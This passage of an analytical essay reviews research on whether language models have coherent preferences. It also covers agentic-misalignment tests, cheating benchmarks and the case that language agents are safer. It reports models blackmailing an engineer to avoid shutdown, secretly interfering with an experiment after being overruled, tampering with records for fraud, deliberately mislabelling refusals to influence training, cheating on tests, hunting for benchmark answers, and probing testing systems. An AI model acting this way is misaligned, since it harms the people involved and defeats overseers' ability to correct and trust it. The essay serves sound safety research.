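Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models chose more decisively and made fewer circular choices, so a utility function described their choices better. The fitted preferences included some that no developer intended, such as valuing the lives of people from some countries above those of people from others.

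They treated decisiveness as a sign of complete preferences, but forced choices between fixed outcomes can't reveal a preferential gap like the one in Thornley's example of the egg and the album.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the fitting with seven models and four kinds of outcome: saving the lives of people of different religions, saving the lives of people from different countries, saving the lives of animals of different species, and enacting various policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and kind of outcome.

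The researchers then tested whether the models would work for the outcomes they had chosen. Each model wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition whose sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the entry won. One version of the prompt offered an outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking, and the other offered one from the bottom third. Three language models judged the entries without knowing which version of the prompt each came from. The researchers also tried other changes to the prompt to check that the judges could detect a difference.

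| First version of the prompt | Second version | First version wins |
|---|---|---|
| Offers an outcome the model ranks high | Offers one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to do its best | Does not | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Would fund a harmful cause | Mentions no cause | 40.5% |

The preferred outcome made no detectable difference to the models' work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. A simple plea for effort improved their work in 25 of the 28, so they had room to improve. The models may have been indifferent to the outcomes, or they may not have believed in the sponsor. But they wrote worse for harmful causes, perhaps because developers train models to avoid helping with harm.

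An expected-utility maximizer that believed the offer and could easily write better would have done so to get the outcome it preferred. The fitted utilities therefore summarize well how these models answer one kind of question, but they are poor evidence that the models pursue the outcomes they choose. The models' preferences might still affect other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues (2026) in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and what they refused to do, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

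In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models carry out whichever task they picked, which made the choices more consequential. The models chose the shorter version of a task more often when it was tedious, such as sorting words, than when it was creative. They avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome and favored abstract questions of the kind they write about when left to themselves. Wang and colleagues think training objectives don't easily explain many of these preferences.

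One measure of coherence is the chance that a model's choices among three random options form a circle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random choices form a circle 1 time in 4. On questions adapted from the website Quora, circles became rarer as general capability rose, with a correlation of −0.67. Some of the weaker models tended to pick whichever option came in a particular position, which creates circles that don't reflect real preferences. Without the most biased models, the correlation was −0.60 on the Quora questions but only −0.25 on professional tasks, and the latter could easily be due to chance. The link between capability and coherence may therefore be partly due to weak models choosing by position.

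### Prices, diagnoses and gambles

To decide whether a gamble is worth taking, an expected-utility maximizer needs to know how much better one outcome is than another, not just which is better.

*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk et al., 2026) tested whether six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, gave consistent answers about how much a customer would pay. Each model read a description of a customer and answered questions on the customer's behalf. Suppose its answers put the most a traveller would pay at $400 for flight A, which costs $300, and $500 for flight B, which costs $350. A leaves the traveller $100 better off and B $150, so B's price could rise by $50 before the traveller stopped preferring it. If asked directly how much B's price could rise, the model should also answer $50.

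No single utility function fitted any model's answers across all nine sets of questions, even after Ford and colleagues averaged 15 replies to each question to reduce noise. The two methods disagreed by more than chance would explain in 40 of 48 comparisons for GPT-5.5 and 41 of 48 for Opus 4.8. They clearly favoured opposite options in one of GPT-5.5's comparisons and six of Opus 4.8's. The best-fitting utility function missed GPT-5.5's answers by about 2% of typical prices for apartments, 4% for flights and 19% for hotels.

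The models were judging somebody else's preferences, and each question came in a separate conversation, the setup in which Filbry and colleagues found the most contradictions. Ford and colleagues didn't ask people the same questions, and people's stated prices also depend on how a researcher asks. The results are usually enough to predict which flight these models would recommend, but not to derive an exact utility function.

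In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied beliefs and preferences together. They asked four models how likely a patient was to have an illness, and asked separately whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer the decision. Then they fitted a penalty for each kind of mistake and for deferring. Suppose the penalty is 5 for missing an illness, 1 for a false alarm and 0.4 for deferring. A model that minimizes its expected penalty should diagnose when the probability of illness is above 0.6, rule the illness out below 0.08, and defer in between.

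| Model | Decisions that match the costs it reports | Match the fitted costs | Match the fitted costs when the prompt includes its own probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high thinking | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The middle column needs some caution because in some settings the models nearly always deferred, and a cost function that assigns a low cost to deferring will fit that policy whatever produced it. This illustrates Shah's point that any behaviour maximizes something. The last column is more impressive, because the models made more definite decisions once they could see a probability. GPT-5 with high thinking then acted as an expected-cost minimizer would in every case. But the costs that it and the other models reported predicted their decisions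 poorly, so an overseer who asked a model what it was trying to achieve would often get the wrong answer.

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning before answering also made models' choices between gambles more consistent. Models that reasoned satisfied the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms more often. With reasoning on, Qwen3-4B almost always took a gamble if its expected payoff was higher than the sure amount on offer, and otherwise almost always declined it. It also nearly always chose a known 50% chance over an unknown chance. That resembles the caution Gilboa and colleagues defend, although a Bayesian who considered the two bets equally good could also pick the known one every time.

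A few words in the prompt could change a language model's choices. When Tak and colleagues told the model to act mildly afraid, it never gambled. A utility function fitted to a language model may describe the character it is playing in that conversation, and the next user can ask for a different character.

### Pressure toward coherence

A model can be highly capable and still incoherent. Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person nearly five hours, and Opus 4.8, a later model in the same series, still gave prices that no single utility function fits. Anyone who argues that a competent system must be close to a Bayesian agent has to explain such cases. Bales's weaker prediction, that optimization will bring coherence mainly where incoherence hurts performance, fits these results better. However, none of these experiments included the models that reached 27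 hours on the same measure, and those models may be more coherent.

Filbry and colleagues' games also give a reason to expect models' updating to improve, because poor updating made the models fail. Developers who reward a model for identifying the right protein also reward whatever thinking finds it, even if they don't care about Bayes' rule, and in ProteinWorld no method does better on average than Bayes' rule. Mikulik and colleagues' small networks became nearly Bayesian through that kind of training.

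Newer language models may no longer need a separate program to do Bayesian updating in 20 Questions. Choudhury and colleagues built BED-LLM, a program that asks a language model only for simple judgments and does the Bayesian calculations itself. It helped earlier models, but when Filbry and colleagues tried it with three newer reasoning models, it had no consistent advantage over asking the model to do everything. This comparison doesn't isolate the models' ability to update, since the newer models are also better at many other things.

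The case that training pushes models toward consistent preferences is weaker. Sobotka and colleagues' players lost points by not acting on information they had, so training them to win would push them to choose moves with higher expected payoffs. But the game defines those payoffs, so such training could make a model very good at maximizing whatever score a task sets without giving it a stable utility function across tasks. None of these studies showed that making a model's own preferences more consistent improved its work, and in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment those preferences had no visible effect on the work.

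Imran and colleagues warn that a model with coherent beliefs and coherent preferences would be close to an expected-utility maximizer, and could resist correction if its preferences conflicted with ours. Better updating could increase the danger well before preferences became coherent. The delivery robot with circular preferences among parcels, for example, would hide more effectively if it could better predict when the technician would come. Better updating could also make the danger harder to measure, because a model that learns more from small clues is more likely to work out when people are testing it.

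## Language-model agents that chose harmful actions in tests

A language model with inconsistent beliefs and preferences can still do harm if a prompt gives it a goal and it finds a harmful way to achieve it. In 2025 Anthropic published experiments in which models from many developers handled tasks at fictional organizations. Some of the models took seriously harmful actions, which Anthropic called agentic misalignment. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that in the best-known test, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time.

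### Blackmail to avoid a shutdown

In one version of the test, the agent's goal was to serve American interests. It learned from the organization's emails that new leaders with different priorities had approved its shutdown, and that the employee in charge of the shutdown was having an affair. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the reasoning that models often wrote before choosing blackmail. The agent reasoned that it had to prevent the shutdown, which would end its ability to serve American interests, and that using the affair as leverage would be the most effective way to do so. It recognized that this might be blackmail and went ahead.

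This case fits the two-premise argument about the delivery robot. In its written reasoning, the agent neither estimated how likely the threat was to work nor weighed the value of one outcome against another. The network might have represented such probabilities and values without writing them down, but the choice doesn't require them.

Kutasov and colleagues attribute the behaviour mostly to a gap in training. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary conversations without tools. When put in charge of an email account, the model seems to have treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved like the AI systems in the fiction in its training data. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 did harm more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. This is hard to explain with a stable utility function, since the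 name did not affect the results of sabotage.

Training Sonnet 4 on examples of an AI declining to do harm in similar scenarios reduced its average rate of harmful behaviour over three tests only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included reasoning about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%. Training the model to advise users on their own ethical dilemmas worked at least as well with far less text, although the AI in those examples had no harmful action to take.

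After the advice training, the agent in the blackmail test still listed blackmail as an option but rejected it as a betrayal of basic ethical principles. So the training worked by giving the agent a reason to reject the harmful plan, which Omohundro's chess robot lacked, and not by removing the agent's ability to predict or plan.

Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on these tests. Such scores can overstate how well a model behaves in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios much like the blackmail test, scored close to zero on that test but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did.

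### Newer models in new scenarios

In a follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for failures in newer models from six developers. In one scenario, the agent works in an AI laboratory and has objected to an experiment that would remove another model's ability to report on itself. Its managers have overruled it, and it now has to run the experiment. In another scenario, the founder of a failing company asks the agent for help with paperwork that would hide a payment he made to himself. The table gives results for some of the models, out of 20 runs each.

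| Model | Secretly interfered with the experiment | Interfered without permission but told the team | Tampered with records for the founder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 | 6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 10 | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 | 8 | 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 1 |

These numbers don't reliably rank the models. Lynch and colleagues developed each scenario by trying it on a few models and adjusting it, so a low score may only mean that nobody found the version that would lead that model to choose the harmful action. Also, with only 20 runs, a result of 11 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about a third to three-quarters.

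In the fraud scenario, the user supplied the harmful goal, and the agent only had to be obedient and competent. The agents in the laboratory scenario acted on a moral goal they had learned in training. Thorstad hoped that even imperfect moral learning would lead an AI to accept shutdown rather than disempower people, but what these agents had learned of morality gave many of them a reason to override the people in charge.

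GPT-5.5 also behaved very differently across runs of the fraud scenario. It sometimes helped the founder mislead his investors. In one run it refused, and in another it ignored his order to stop and warned the investors. Some of this variation may be due to which files it read, since it found stronger evidence of fraud in the run where it warned the investors. But nobody could have inferred one stable ranking of outcomes from its behaviour.

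### A label with consequences

A simpler experiment by Lynch and colleagues gives the clearest evidence that a predicted result can drive a harmful choice. A model read a record of another AI refusing an order on ethical grounds and had to label the record "compliant" or "non-compliant". The correct label was "non-compliant". The researchers changed only the prompt's description of how the labels would be used.

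Claude Mythos Preview, acting as the judge, wrongly labelled refusals "compliant" 85.6% of the time when the prompt said that developers would train future models to avoid whatever was labelled "non-compliant". The rate was 27.8% when the prompt didn't mention using the labels for training, and 16.7% when it said that developers would train models to avoid whatever was labelled "compliant", which meant that the wrong label would discourage refusals. For Claude Opus 4.8, reversing the consequence cut wrong labels from 74.4% to 3.3%. Models from other developers mostly gave the correct label even when it would discourage refusals, but the researchers had picked records on subjects that Claude models tend to care about.

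An expected-utility maximizer would behave like this too. Let $b$ be how much the judge values preserving the refusals, $c$ how much it dislikes giving a false label, and $p$ the probability that developers will use the label as the prompt describes. It lies when

$$p\,b > c.$$

Reversing the consequence changes the sign of $b$, so the judge should stop lying. But any system that prefers one predicted result to another would react the same way, whether or not it handles probabilities. To find out whether the judge handles them, researchers would have to vary $p$ while keeping the stakes the same, for instance by telling the judge that only one label in a hundred will reach the training data, and check whether it lies less.

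The judges' choices also depended heavily on wording. A stricter definition of "non-compliant" cut Mythos Preview's rate of false labels from 85.6% to 6.7%, even though the consequence for future models was unchanged. Under the stricter definition, it returned no valid label in 75.6% of cases, mostly because it refused to give one. A utility function could fit this change if the new definition made the false label seem more like a lie, which would raise $c$. But nobody had measured $c$ beforehand, so this explanation works only after the fact. When given an official option to decline, Claude judges usually took it, but Sonnet 4.6 still gave the false label 26.7% of the time.

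### Cheating on ordinary tasks

Agents also do things their users wouldn't want when nobody has given them a dilemma. In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan (2026) launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public set of safety tests that includes one for cheating. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that the cheating test puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one case, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

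OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, 0.8%, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 were both at 4.1%. Faisal gives 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Even at 0.8%, an agent would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities, if each were independent.

Rates of cheating vary a lot between tests. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports rates of 11% for Opus 5.5 and 78% for Grok on CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one set of tasks. In another case, Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which published test it was taking, then searched for the answers.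 It had to infer which test it was from small clues, but it didn't need to use Bayes' rule to do so.

Training seems to matter more than general capability. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models and found reward-hacking rates from 0% to 13.9%, which varied sharply with how developers had trained the models after the initial stage of predicting text. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes tests that asked models to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated system, within set rules. It reports that every model tested tried to cheat some of the time, with no clear trend as models became more capable.

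Some of this cheating follows the same steps as the blackmail. The agent aims to pass a check, predicts what will pass, and plans accordingly. But AISI found that models often wrote no reasoning about the cheating itself, so some of it may be habit. A system rewarded in training for passing checks could learn a shortcut without predicting anything, much as the Q-learning robot learned to hide from technicians.

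### How far to trust the tests

Critics can fairly call the blackmail test contrived. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team as saying that the point was to have results for policymakers that were "visceral enough to land with people". A scenario that gives an agent a goal, a threat and a secret about the person making the threat can show that the agent is capable of blackmail, but not how often agents will blackmail people in actual use.

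Some evidence also comes from outside such scenarios. Lynch and colleagues describe a real incident in which a volunteer on a software project rejected an autonomous agent's contribution, and the agent published a personal attack on him to get the decision reversed. In one of AISI's tests, which wasn't written to tempt the model, a setup mistake had made the task impossible. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems. This did no damage.

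Another objection is that the models were playing a role. Kutasov and colleagues' explanation partly accepts this. To test their explanation, they trained a model on documents about Claude's principles and stories about well-behaved AIs, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Role-play is a good reason to doubt that the model has a lasting goal of its own, but a role-playing model with a real email account can still threaten a real person.

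Models may also recognize that they are being tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its 20 laboratory runs that the situation might be an evaluation. It did this, and secretly interfered, more often than any other model. It interfered in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, which is too small a difference to show that suspicion caused the sabotage. A model may misbehave more freely if it thinks it is in a story, or behave better than it would in real use if it thinks its developers are watching. Low rates of harmful action are therefore less reassuring, especially for models that could have read about a published test in their training data.

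### Consistent aims and scattered errors

If agents behave so differently from run to run, future accidents may have little to do with goals. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, set out to measure this. They gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}.$$

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results scatter around that average. The model's error-incoherence is the share of its total error across all the questions that comes from variance.

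| Where the robot stops | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 metres past the door | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 metres short or 3 metres past, equally often | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| At the door or 6 metres past it, equally often | 9 | 9 | 0.5 |

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on exam questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. They also trained small transformers to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface.

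| What they found | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The longer models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of error from variance | Accidents on long jobs, different each time |
| On easy questions, larger models had lower error-incoherence | Fewer mistakes, but more often the same one |
| On the hardest questions, larger models had the same or higher error-incoherence, though the trend was noisy | Accidents on hard jobs, even with better models |
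| Larger transformers imitating the algorithm reduced bias faster than variance | The right aim, with unreliable execution |

Longer runs had higher error-incoherence even when the team compared runs on the same question, so the effect of length isn't only due to hard questions taking longer. The longer runs were about as accurate as the shorter ones. The researchers conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

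However, their measure can make planned harm look accidental. Suppose a run scores 1 if the agent takes a given harmful action and 0 if it doesn't, and $p$ is the probability that it does. The squared bias is $p^2$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$, so the error-incoherence is $1-p$. Claude Opus 4's 96% blackmail rate gives an error-incoherence of 0.04, which means the error is almost all bias. An agent that blackmailed someone in one run out of 20 would have an error-incoherence of 0.95, even if it planned the blackmail from start to finish.

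Varied actions can also serve one aim. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, sometimes by changing settings and sometimes by rewriting code. Its methods varied a lot, but there was almost no variance in whether the experiment went ahead as approved.

Hägele and colleagues acknowledge a further limit. Their tasks had clear right answers, so the models' training had presumably not taught them to aim at something else. The researchers worry that bias would dominate as models improve if developers reward the wrong thing. Gray Swan's results and the o3 checkpoints that sided with their grader come from that kind of training.

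They also argue that systems which optimize a fixed goal are a tiny fraction of all possible systems, so we shouldn't expect to get one without considerable effort. This argument has the same problem as counting permutations of a reward function, because developers don't pick systems at random. They also put considerable effort into training models to finish jobs, and some of that effort reduces variance directly. When the researchers averaged o4-mini's answers over several attempts, its variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, while its bias stayed the same. An agent can't average over emails it has already sent, but it can check its plan before sending them, which makes it more dangerous if its goal is wrong.

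### The case that language agents are safer

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini drew a much more hopeful conclusion from the way language-model agents work. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, describe agents that keep their goals, beliefs and plans as sentences in a file, and call on a language model to reason about them. They argue that this helps with three problems:

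- Developers don't have to express a goal as a mathematical reward, which is easy to get wrong. They can write "put the red blocks on the blue ones", and the model's common sense does the rest.
- An agent told to open chests will understand that spare keys are useless, so it won't hoard them as Langosco's agent did.
- People, or a weaker AI, can read the agent's plans and stop the dangerous ones.

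According to a footnote, such agents might perform worse because they don't reason with probabilities and utilities, but developers could add both. The argument for safety doesn't depend on leaving them out.

The evidence on cheating undermines the claim about rewards. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that models cheated even though they showed they knew users didn't want it, and disavowed cheating when asked. Having the common sense to understand an instruction wasn't enough to make them follow it. Developers still train the underlying model with rewards, so a badly chosen reward can affect how an agent behaves even when its instructions are in clear English.

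A similar point applies to the keys example. A language model can easily tell a means from an end, but Claude 4's safety training still failed to generalize. The model's good behaviour in conversations didn't carry over to tasks that involved using tools.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also thought the language model was unlikely to use an agent to pursue a secret goal of its own, partly because nobody would tell the model that its outputs controlled an agent. Developers now routinely tell models this and train them to control agents.

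Their point about readable plans is better supported. The blackmailing agents spelled out their reasoning, and so did Gemini 3.1 Pro when it decided to interfere quietly. AISI often catches cheating with an AI monitor and people who read the records. But the models it tested often cheated without writing about it, and when asked afterwards, they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. A monitor therefore has to watch what an agent does as well as what it writes.

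To show how much difference language agents could make, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from four probabilities that Carlsmith gave in 2021. Each is conditional on the ones above it and on someone building AI with general human-level abilities. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini then lower the first three, by a large amount in one version and a modest amount in another. The last column is a different calculation, in which language agents are easier to catch but no easier to make safe.

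| | Carlsmith | Large cuts | Modest cuts | Only easier to catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems are much harder to build than power-seeking ones | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Some systems meet a situation that makes them seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
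| Chance of catastrophe | 10% | 0.05% | 1.9% | 5% |

Most of the reduction they hope for comes from assuming that language agents are easier to make safe as well as easier to catch. The tests give that assumption some support, since Anthropic eliminated blackmail in its own test largely by teaching models, in plain language, why it is wrong. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know whether the same lessons will hold for a far more capable agent.
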